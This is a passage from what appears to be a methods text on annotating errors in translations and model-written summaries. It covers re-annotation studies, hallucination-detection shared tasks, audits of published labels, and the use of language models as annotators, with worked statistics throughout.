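A study of translation offers better evidence that a second round can improve span annotations. It uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme in which professional translators compare a translation with its source and mark each error. They give each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, major or minor. The translation's score is the sum of its errors, weighted mainly by severity.

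In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had three translators separately mark errors in each of a set of news documents translated from Chinese into English or from English into German. The translators later reviewed documents that already contained marks, and could delete, change or add marks. For each document, one randomly chosen translator received their own earlier marks, and the other two received each other's. The translators also reviewed marks made by two automatic systems, and were not told where any of the marks came from.

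The table gives their changes as percentages of the marks they started with.

| | Own marks | Another translator's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English: deleted | 11 | 25 | 29 |
| Chinese–English: changed | 8 | 13 | 23 |
| Chinese–English: added | 30 | 59 | 174 |
| English–German: deleted | 10 | 21 | 25 |
| English–German: changed | 6 | 12 | 28 |
| English–German: added | 41 | 55 | 202 |

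Translators who reviewed their own annotations added 30 percent more marks in one language pair and 41 percent in the other. They also deleted some, so the totals grew by about 19 and 31 percent. They mark translations for a living, yet they evidently missed many errors on the first reading.

The additions allow a rough estimate of how much one reading catches. Suppose every mark is correct, and each reading finds a share r of the errors nobody has marked yet. The first reading finds r of all errors, and the second adds r(1 − r):

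added marks ÷ earlier marks = r(1 − r) ÷ r = 1 − r

By this formula, the translators who reread their own marks had found 70 percent of the errors the first time in Chinese–English and 59 percent in English–German. When another translator did the second reading, the estimates are 41 and 45 percent. The estimates from rereading one's own marks are probably too high, because people tend to overlook the same error twice. Those from a second translator may be too low, because a stricter colleague adds marks that the first translator had considered and rejected.

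Riley and colleagues had no list of true errors, so they tested accuracy indirectly. Of the three translators of a document, A reviews A's own marks while B and C review each other's, so A and the other two never see each other's marks. The researchers then compared A's marks with those of B and C, using character-level F1 with half credit where the severities differed. The table averages the results for B and C.

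| Marks compared | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides' first marks | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| A's revised marks, B's and C's first marks | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| A's first marks, B's and C's revised marks | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Both sides' revised marks | 0.37 | 0.39 |

A rise in agreement between groups that have not talked to each other is stronger evidence of real errors than a consensus within a group that has discussed its marks. If C marks a sound phrase and B, in the same group, leaves the mark in place out of politeness, B and C will agree more, but B will not agree more with A, who is in another group. For agreement between the groups to rise, both must have moved independently toward marking the same words, most likely because those words contain real errors.

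More marking alone does not produce such a rise. Take Ana and Ben again, who each marked 10 words in 100 and shared 4, for an F1 of 0.40. If Ana adds three words at random, an average of 0.2 of them will match Ben's marks, and F1 will fall to 0.37. The translators' additions must have matched the other side's marks much more often than random ones would have.

Revision also made the two sides agree more often on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal. Agreement rose from 53 to 57 percent for Chinese–English and from 57 to 65 percent for English–German.

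The gains were modest, and agreement remained low. Translators could also share a mistaken objection, such as to a correct but unfashionable idiom, in which case their revised marks would converge on an error that isn't there.

The researchers also measured how readily reviewers accept a mark they are shown. In one document for each language pair, they planted false marks on one or two tokens that none of the three translators had marked. They labeled each a major error with a random category and mixed it in with real marks. Reviewers left 13 percent of the planted marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 percent in English–German. A few reviewers account for much of this, since the medians were only 9 and 14 percent and one English–German translator kept 79 percent. Because the categories were random, many of the planted marks must have been easy to reject. Reviewers would probably keep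 a colleague's mistaken but plausible mark more often.

Starting from the automatic marks took less human work, because nobody had to annotate the text first. The human annotators had originally found 2.7 times as many errors as the systems, so reviewers had many to add. Even so, the reviewers' results agreed better with the revised human marks than unaided first readings did in nearly every comparison, and the reviewers took 2 to 12 percent less time.

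Riley and colleagues did not compare re-annotation with pooling two translators' separate marks, which takes the same number of readings. Pooling would keep the marks independent but would also keep all the false alarms. A reviewer can remove some false alarms but may also remove real errors that only one person noticed. The findings may carry over poorly to open-ended text. A translator can settle many doubts by checking the source, whereas someone reviewing a mark for a missing explanation has to decide how much a reader needs to know.

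### Keeping the disagreement

A project can also publish the disagreement instead of settling it. In *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe SHROOM, a competition for systems that detect fluent output with unsupported content. Five crowd workers judged whether each of 4,000 translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions contained only information that a reference text supported. The dataset records the majority verdict and the share of workers who saw a problem. The organizers scored systems on how often they matched the majority verdict and how closely the probabilities they output followed the shares.

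About 30 percent of the items split the workers three to two. One such item turned on whether the word "cigarette" implies tobacco. A majority label hides how fragile these verdicts are, since one person's change of mind would reverse them. They also limit what a score means. A system that got every other item right and guessed on the split ones would match the majority about 85 percent of the time:

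0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

The best system scored 0.847. Mickus and colleagues conclude that unsupported content is a matter of degree, about which different speakers form different opinions.

The split votes alone don't establish this, because careless answers to clear questions would also produce them. If each of five workers independently gives the wrong answer with probability e, the chance of a three-to-two split is:

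10 × e² × (1 − e)²

An error rate of 20 percent would split 26 percent of items, and an error rate of 25 percent would split 35 percent. The observed share of split items lies between 26 and 35 percent. Mickus and colleagues concede that five judgements per item are too few to rule out chance. However, they reviewed 200 answers by ten workers, including the five fastest, and could reconstruct a reason for every answer. That counts against mere carelessness, although someone looking for a reason behind a yes-or-no answer can usually find one.

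The 2025 edition, Mu-SHROOM, asked for exact spans in answers by language models in 14 languages. Its "hard" gold labels covered the text that more than half the annotators had marked, and its "soft" gold labels recorded the share who had marked each stretch. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, relabeled the English practice data themselves. Their marks had an average overlap of 0.43 with the hard labels (intersection over union), and the best of them reached 0.48. Their best automatic system reached 0.57.

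Huang and colleagues describe this as better-than-human accuracy, but overlap with the official labels measures only agreement with how the majority of one group applied one guide. Careful outsiders can disagree with those labels without being wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that they fell short because they lacked the exact reference texts and may have followed different guidelines. They also tuned some of their systems' instructions on the official labels.

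In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the shares for a new edition on text about images and added five flaw types, such as invention and miscounting. But they changed the overlap rule to count every character that anyone marked. If one annotator marks a sentence of 20 words and the other two mark only 5 of those words, the gold span is 5 words under the 2025 rule and 20 under the 2026 rule. Because the shares are published, later users can apply either rule, which a single consensus label would not allow.

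### Telling oversights from differences of opinion

Consensus and shares suit different kinds of disagreement. Consensus works well when one annotator has missed an error, because whoever found it can point to the evidence and the others can check it. A single label also makes it easier to count errors or calculate recall, which is why the experts who adjudicated the *STORYSUMM* labels needed one.

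Shares of annotators who marked a flaw represent borderline cases more accurately. A lone dissenter faces no pressure to agree, and users can decide how many votes a flaw needs. But a low share can mean either that the flaw is doubtful or that it is hard to notice, so a detector trained to match the shares would learn to be unsure about errors that people overlook.

The village library passage shows how to separate the two. Suppose three annotators mark it separately. Each then works alone to review the others' marks, without seeing names or vote counts, and accepts or rejects each one. The votes below are invented.

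| Span | First vote | Second vote | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,500 a day" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Two people missed a real error. |
| "Ellen" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | They differ over how much introduction a character needs. |
| "4,000 books" | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | One person raised a false alarm and withdrew it. |

The arithmetic error and the false alarm get the same share of votes in the first round, so a majority rule would discard both and pooling would keep both. The second vote distinguishes them while preserving the disagreement about Ellen.

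This procedure borrows most of its design from Riley and colleagues, but lets every annotator vote on every mark. It takes much less work than a second full reading, but without that reading it won't recover an error that all three missed. A project that uses it should report agreement from the first vote only, and should plant some false marks to measure how often annotators accept them.

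## When annotators agree and still miss errors

To find errors that agreeing annotators had missed, Subbiah and colleagues had different people label the same 96 story summaries in different ways.

They took 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging under 800 words, and had three GPT or Claude models summarize each one. Remarks about a story's themes did not count as errors. The researchers then collected labels under three protocols:

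- **Sentence by sentence:** Three Upwork freelancers who had passed a short test judged every sentence and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- **Experts:** Three of the paper's authors judged each summary as a whole, then discussed every disagreement until they reached one verdict. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries.
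- **Suggested errors:** GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three other freelancers wrote a response to each suggestion and judged the summary as a whole.

For the final labels, the researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if the experts or the freelancers working by sentence had flagged it. They reviewed the GPT-4 protocol's flags and kept only those they considered real. By these labels, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

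| Protocol | Kappa | Summaries flagged | Flags kept | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 | 35 | 58% |
| Experts | 0.27 | 43 | 43 | 72% |
| Suggested errors | 0.23 | 65 | 50 | 83% |

The protocol with the highest agreement found the fewest unfaithful summaries. The kappas are not strictly comparable, because one compares verdicts on sentences and the others compare verdicts on whole summaries. Even so, 0.85 would satisfy almost any reviewer, and a project that stopped there would have reported 64 percent of the summaries as faithful instead of 38 percent. (The paper's text says this protocol found two thirds of the errors, but its counts give 35 of 60.)

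The experts did better but still missed 17 unfaithful summaries, and the freelancers working by sentence had caught 11 of those.

### Errors that readers pass over

In one story, a girl says "I'll see you tomorrow" to a stray terrier with such feeling that the dog thinks his name is Tomorrow. The summary introduces "a small terrier named Tomorrow", and only the experts objected. The story states that the terrier knew his name was Tomorrow, so a reader who looks for a supporting line will find one, and will miss the error unless they remember that the dog is mistaken.

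In another story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then calls her "Karen". The summary attributes both actions to one man. Only the freelancers who had GPT-4's suggestions flagged this summary. Its gist is right, since the woman is rejected and insulted, and nothing in the sentence prompts a reader to check who spoke.

According to Subbiah and colleagues, the errors that every protocol caught tend to concern a story's main events, while those that are harder to catch concern small details or twists of meaning.

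### How much the readers matter

Mechanical Turk workers called 97 percent of summaries faithful, Upwork freelancers 64 percent, and the paper's authors 45 percent. These figures probably cover only the 33 summaries by older models, not all 96. The paper's appendix gives the same 64 and 45 percent for those 33, whereas the authors judged 55 percent of the full set faithful.

The appendix also describes two kinds of help that the researchers tried and dropped. The counts below are calculated from its percentages for the 33 summaries, 25 of which ended up labeled unfaithful.

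| Readers | Task | Flagged | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Whole summary | 1 | 1 at most |
| Upwork | Whole summary | 12 | 12 |
| Upwork | Sentence by sentence | 15 | 15 |
| Authors | Whole summary, then discussion | 18 | 18 |
| Upwork | Whole summary, with a critique by Claude | 12 | 9 |
| Upwork | Whole summary, with one suspected error argued both ways | 19 | 16 |
| Upwork | Whole summary, with a list of suspected errors | 22 | 21 |

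Recruiting annotators from Upwork instead of Mechanical Turk made far more difference than having them judge sentences instead of whole summaries. The groups were tiny and contained different people, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. The labels also favor the sentence-by-sentence and expert protocols, because the researchers accepted flags from those protocols without review.

Claude's critiques did not help. In one, Claude correctly identified an error but then concluded that the summary was consistent "aside from the minor inconsistency". A hurried reader could easily think the summary had passed.

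### Estimating what both groups missed

The overlap between the errors two groups find roughly indicates how many both missed. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Subbiah and colleagues report the counts needed for this calculation but do not make it.

The freelancers working by sentence flagged 35 summaries and the experts flagged 43, with 24 in common. The experts therefore caught 24 of the freelancers' 35, or 69 percent. If they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, their 43 would be 69 percent of the total:

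estimated total = 35 × 43 ÷ 24 = 63

Together the two groups had flagged 54 different summaries, so the estimate implies that both had missed about nine others. The protocol with GPT-4's suggestions later turned up six.

The close match is partly luck, because the formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose 100 summaries are unfaithful. Half have an obvious error that each group catches 80 percent of the time, and half have a subtle one that each group catches 10 percent of the time. Each group flags about 45 summaries, and both groups flag about 32.5 of the same ones, nearly all with obvious errors. The formula gives 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62 unfaithful summaries, when there are actually 100.

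The story summaries have this problem too. Errors that were harder for the freelancers to spot were also harder for the experts, who caught 13 of the 14 summaries with an error that all three freelancers had marked, but only 11 of the 21 in which one freelancer had not marked the faulty sentence.

The same reasoning gives an even worse estimate within a single group. If each freelancer independently caught two thirds of the errors, all three would catch 30 percent of them and exactly two would catch 44 percent. Those proportions fit the observed counts well, since all three flagged 14 summaries and exactly two flagged 21. These 35 summaries should then be 74 percent of the total, which gives an estimate of 47 unfaithful summaries, but the researchers eventually found 60. People who do the same task in the same way tend to miss the same things, so a project gets a better estimate by comparing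 groups that worked differently.

False flags have the opposite effect on the estimate. Two groups rarely flag the same text wrongly, so false flags add to the totals but usually not to the overlap. Any false flags among the 35 and the 43 would make the estimate of 63 too high.

Annotators can share wrong answers as well as omissions. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 benchmark paper, had people choose one of four labels for each sentence of a model's answer. After two rounds of training, individuals were right about 77 percent of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89 percent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, agreeing pairs would have been right at least 92 percent of the time:

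0.77² ÷ (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92

That is the worst case, in which an annotator who makes a mistake always picks the same wrong label. If mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong labels, the figure would be 97 percent.

### Confident wording

Tone can lead many readers to overlook the same errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write in either a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table gives the share of texts with a factual error, excluding requests the model refused.

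| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The assertive texts seemed the most accurate to the workers, who reported errors in them at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

The researchers' percentages appear to rest on only about 50 to 60 texts per tone, so the true error rates may differ less than the table suggests. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap between workers and researchers was 5 percentage points for cautious texts and 22 for assertive ones, a difference that chance would not easily produce.

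The missed errors were hard to detect from the agreement scores. In the paper's first experiment, the workers' agreement on factual errors (AC1) was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. Workers who each flagged 16 percent of the texts at random would get the same score.

### Audits of published labels

Several teams have rechecked the labels in published datasets, usually starting with those that differ from a language model's. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) looked at 101 summaries from the pooled dataset by Tang and colleagues that people had labeled consistent but GPT-4 had labeled inconsistent. For 80 of them, an annotator confirmed that GPT-4's explanation identified a real error. At least 6 percent of the dataset's labels were therefore wrong.

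For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could in summaries from an existing dataset, then judged each suggestion themselves. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had called consistent. Across all the summaries in the study, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131.

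The largest increase comes from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts based on supplied documents. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that an earlier re-annotation of 408 of these texts raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Missed errors alone probably do not explain a tenfold rise. The new annotators may also have applied a stricter rule or divided the same errors into more spans. Yu and colleagues audited a larger part of the collection themselves and found 1.68 times as many cases with unsupported content as the original labels recorded.

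Correct labels can look wrong when the definition of an error changes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines question-answering datasets meant to measure whether answers are true. In these datasets, labeling an answer false because the reference text doesn't support it produces mostly false alarms. An audit should therefore apply the original definition of an error, or report separately how many labels changed because the definition did.

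Human labels also contain false errors, which an audit of "consistent" summaries can't reveal. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked labels in both directions, using 1,749 claims from 14 datasets. They reviewed 344 claims on which a model had given a well-argued verdict against the label:

| Outcome of the review | Claims |
|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 |
| The claim was ambiguous | 159 |
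| The model was wrong | 68 |

The published totals imply that, for more than half of the 117 wrong labels, annotators had rejected a claim that the source supported. Some of the ambiguous cases depended on what the annotator knew, such as whether "Red Devils" means Manchester United.

Such corrections can change how automatic checkers rank. After Seo and colleagues fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, a small specialized model called MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine.

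The reviewers in these audits mostly checked cases where a model disagreed with the label, so errors that both the annotators and the model missed stay in the data. Yu and colleagues did inspect 70 cases in which the model and the original label agreed, and found more than 98 percent of them correct. But they left about 1,100 such cases unreviewed, and a sample of 70 can't rule out dozens of wrong labels among them.

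### False errors and how to filter them

Suggestions, like pooled marks, bring in false errors. GPT-4 was instructed to name a possible error even if it found none, so it suggested errors in faithful summaries too. The freelancers with suggestions had flagged 15 of the 36 summaries that the researchers finally judged faithful. All but one of those 15 were by newer models, whose summaries were more often faithful.

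GPT-4 objected to a summary that described a character called Hope as the victim of a curse. The story says the curse was on Hope's father, and the freelancers accepted the objection. But the narrator also says the curse condemned Hope "to this life", so the summary was right. The planted errors in Riley and colleagues' re-annotation study showed that professional translators can make the same mistake.

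Annotators also report false errors without suggestions. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, which do not depend on the request. Their bad first impression evidently made them suspect other errors too.

The GPT-4 protocol flagged 21 summaries that neither the experts nor the freelancers working by sentence had flagged. The researchers reviewed these, found a real error in only six, and removed the other 15. Adding the protocol's flags to the others without this review would have done more harm than good. Review is necessary, but it is much easier than searching for an error because the reviewer knows which words to compare with the source.

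When Zhang and colleagues checked sentences that five models had all flagged, they confirmed between 50 and 89 percent of the flags, depending on which of four datasets the sentences came from. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that the more confidently a group of models contradicted a label, the more often the label was wrong, so a project with little time can start with the most confident objections.

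To measure how consistently reviewers filtered suggestions, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had two of them independently judge the suggestions for 150 summaries. The two reviewers agreed on 88 percent, with a kappa of 0.73, though both could still have accepted the same plausible but false suggestion.

The team dropped 181 summaries with suggestions that the annotators could not settle. One said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had "left" the International Space Station, while the source said only that "the time came for his departure". Dropping such cases makes the remaining labels more reliable but makes the dataset easier than the texts annotators will meet in practice. Of the 500 summaries first labeled consistent, only 284 kept that label.

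## Giving the same guide to a language model

Researchers can also put an annotation guide into a language model's prompt, the instructions it receives, and have the model mark the errors. This is far cheaper than hiring people. Kasner and colleagues estimate that annotating 1,000 of their texts generated from data costs $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Turning the guide into a prompt

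The prompt that Kasner and colleagues used for these texts lists the six flaw types, with a short example of each, followed by rules for doubtful cases. A forecast may give 11°C where the data have 10.71°C, for instance, and annotators should skip any span they are unsure about. For each error, the model must return a reason, the exact words and the type. For the village library passage, one entry might look like this:

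| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason | The library had been closed for two years. |
| Text | "stayed open throughout" |
| Type | Contradictory |

The model writes its reason for each mark before making the mark. GPT-4o still sometimes marked a passage after giving a reason why the passage was correct. Leaving out the reasons made little difference to the scores of the two models tested without them.

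Software then searches the text for the quoted words. Asking the model for their positions instead is unreliable. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, asked four models for both the words and their positions, and at least 80 percent of the positions did not match the quoted words. The researchers used the first match for the quoted words, which may be the wrong one if a phrase occurs twice. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, found that the most robust format had the model copy out the whole text with tags around each span. Quoting the spans was competitive and took less output.

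### How closely models match people

Kasner and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models marked errors in 2,854 translations and 1,200 texts generated from data, and propaganda techniques in 100 news articles. The table gives the F1 score between the human marks and the best model's marks for each task.

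| Task | Types | Best model | Type must match | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts generated from data | 6 | o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Translations | 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Propaganda | 18 | Gemini 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

On the texts generated from data, three of the models agreed with the crowd workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. Thresholds for marking an error differed widely, however. People found no errors in 66 percent of the translations, while Llama 3.3 left only 6 percent unmarked.

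Agreement between humans can be just as low. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of longer hotel descriptions. Two groups of crowd workers and several models marked claims that were incorrect, misleading or not checkable. The table gives the F1 of the second human group and each model against the first human group.

| Compared with the first group | Longer descriptions, type must match | Longer, any type | Shorter descriptions, type must match | Shorter, any type |
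|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human group | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Schmidtová and colleagues write that no model reached the human level, but GPT-4o did reach it on the shorter descriptions when error types had to match. This is little reason to recommend GPT-4o, which made 298 marks on those descriptions, compared with 144 and 161 by the two human groups, and often gave nonsensical reasons. The human marks were also poor. Experts checked a sample of them and found that slightly over half contained no error.

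Professional translators agree better, at least on common errors. Almaghout and colleagues gave adapted human guidelines to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows F1 on German and English translations from 2023.

| Marks compared | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
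| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Human span agreement in the study was at most 0.51, even though two spans counted as a match if they shared a single character. On a new set of translations in 70 language pairs, it was 0.36. People agreed on some rare error types almost as poorly as the models did, so a score near zero for currency format is little evidence of a weakness specific to the models.

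Qwen3.5, the only one of the four models released in 2026, did no better than the others on spans of any type. But the researchers had switched off its reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer, and Kasner and colleagues found that models with reasoning generally did better.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 against professional annotators on translated test questions, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Mistral Large scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Each language had only one human annotator, so nobody knows how well a second professional would have scored.

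### Scoring a model against people who disagree

When annotators disagree this much, a model's F1 score against their annotations is hard to interpret. Suppose a text has ten real flaws, three of them obvious. Each annotator finds the three obvious flaws and a random two of the other seven, and also makes five false marks that nobody else makes.

| Annotator compared with one person | Real flaws found | False marks | Average F1 |
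|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| A model that marks only the obvious flaws | 3 | 0 | 0.46 |
| A perfect model | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

The perfect model can't score above 0.50, because half of the person's marks are false and the person missed half of the flaws. A model that finds only three of the ten flaws scores almost as well. Both models beat the second person, so a score above the human level does not show that a model finds more flaws than people do.

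Models also look better when human annotators agree less with each other. Almaghout and colleagues compared agreement on the overall scores calculated from the marked errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 20 of the 32 language pairs without English, but in only 5 of the 38 pairs with English, where human agreement was higher. The researchers warn against concluding that the model could replace people in the pairs where its agreement was higher.

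A model can also raise its F1 by learning the habits of one group of annotators. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pooled texts from six datasets in which people had marked unsupported spans. On answers based on a supplied document, GPT-5-mini, working from a prompt alone, had an F1 of 0.60. A version of the older Llama 2 trained on labels from RAGTruth, the collection those answers came from, reached 0.87. On questions with no supplied document, the Llama 2 model's F1 fell to 0.37, slightly below GPT-5-mini's 0.40.

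The older model had probably learned what RAGTruth's annotators tend to mark. An earlier re-annotation of some RAGTruth texts had raised the number of marked spans tenfold, so GPT-5-mini may also have lost points for finding real errors that the original annotators missed.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two people review summaries where models disagreed with the human labels. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. The prompt included only a one-sentence definition of an unsupported claim and no list of flaw types. But the reviewers saw the models' reasons and may have been too easily persuaded, like some of the freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

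### Checking the marks one by one

Another way to judge a model is to check whether each of its marks is correct. Kasner and colleagues did this for 216 marks by their six models, without knowing which model had made which mark. They judged 57 entirely wrong and another 27 assigned to the wrong type. Half of the marks came from the texts generated from data, and the results for that half are close to the crowd workers' results.

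| Marks on texts generated from data | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong type | Wrong | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 52 | 14 | 13 | 26 | 3 |
| Crowd workers | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |

The models varied widely in accuracy. None of o3-mini's 18 marks on these texts was entirely wrong, compared with 10 of GPT-4o's 18. Some mistakes involved conventions, such as marking a rounded number as misleading, and a clearer rule might prevent them. Others came from misreading the data, such as claiming that wind speeds were missing when they were included.

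The sample contained the same number of marks for each type, so it over-represents rare types and does not give the error rate for all marks. It still helps explain the low F1, because the models' correct marks had only a 24 percent overlap with the crowd workers' marks when types had to match, and 51 percent when they did not.

For incoherence, Chang and colleagues built their automatic measure, BooookScore, around this kind of check. They sorted the human marks on GPT-4's book summaries into eight flaw types, many of them similar to SNaC's. The prompt contains definitions of the types and two summaries with 42 annotated sentences. GPT-4 then goes through a new summary one sentence at a time, with the whole summary in view. For each sentence, it either reports no confusion or writes a question and names a type. The summary's score is the share of sentences without a flaw:

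BooookScore = sentences without a marked flaw ÷ all sentences

When GPT-4 instead judged a whole summary at once, it asked too many trivial questions.

People checked GPT-4's marks in the same way as the human marks, and accepted 78.2 percent of GPT-4's and 79.7 percent of the human ones. This is good evidence that GPT-4's precision was close to the human annotators'.

Chang and colleagues did not measure recall, since each summary had only one human annotator. They found that scores based on GPT-4's marks were close to those based on human marks, at 82.4 against 82.1 percent for one way of producing the summaries and 90.8 against 89.4 percent for another. But the marks themselves differed, as GPT-4 marked missing details more readily than people did and repetition less readily.

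### Whether the guide helps people and models alike

A guide is much easier to test on a model than on people, because the same model can annotate the same texts with and without the guide. Kasner and colleagues did this with two models on 84 texts they had labeled themselves. The table gives the F1 scores when error types had to match.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| List of types, without the examples and rules | 0.11 | 0.20 |
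| Full guide | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Full guide and five annotated texts | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The full guide helped both models and led them to mark fewer spans. Some of the gain may have come from choosing better types rather than finding more errors. The test removed the short examples and the rules together, so it can't show which mattered.

These effects are easier to separate in studies of a simpler task, marking disease names in medical abstracts. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, gave GPT-4o a guide written for people. Its F1 for exact matches of both type and boundaries rose from 0.36 to 0.46. When any overlap counted as a match, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.94, but recall fell from 0.70 to 0.66. With the guide, the model was better at deciding which terms count as diseases and how to label them, but it didn't find more of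 them.

Newer models also gain from a guide, but much less from revisions to it. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek on three medical datasets. On the disease-name dataset, the original guide raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73. Having the models revise the guide after comparing their annotations with gold labels on ten documents typically added only 0.01 to 0.03. An annotation had to match the gold label's boundaries and type exactly to count as correct, so the scores mostly show how well the models learned the dataset's conventions.

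Rulings on borderline cases may also teach people little more than conventions. However, no study here compared people and models both with and without the same guide, so the size of the benefit to each is unknown. *Universal NER v2* (2026) comes closest, on the related task of marking names in 19 datasets. It reports that the best of three models, given exactly the same guidelines as people, had an average F1 of 0.497 against a human annotator, compared with 0.741 between people. That gap may partly reflect what the annotators learned outside the written guide.

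Worked examples have mixed effects on models. The five annotated texts helped Llama 3.3 but not DeepSeek-R1, and Almaghout and colleagues saw no improvement from examples. Chang and colleagues call definitions and examples critical to precision, but based on informal early trials. In the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues asked the models to be more lenient and showed them a correct summary, but the models marked more errors.

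Models can also fail to apply a rule that people follow. In a second set of translations, from 2025, Almaghout and colleagues instructed the models to give zero to any translation in the wrong language variant. About 60 percent of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators consistently gave these zero, with an alpha above 0.90, but all four models gave them high scores because the meaning was right. A project that reuses a human guide should test the model on texts that break each important rule.
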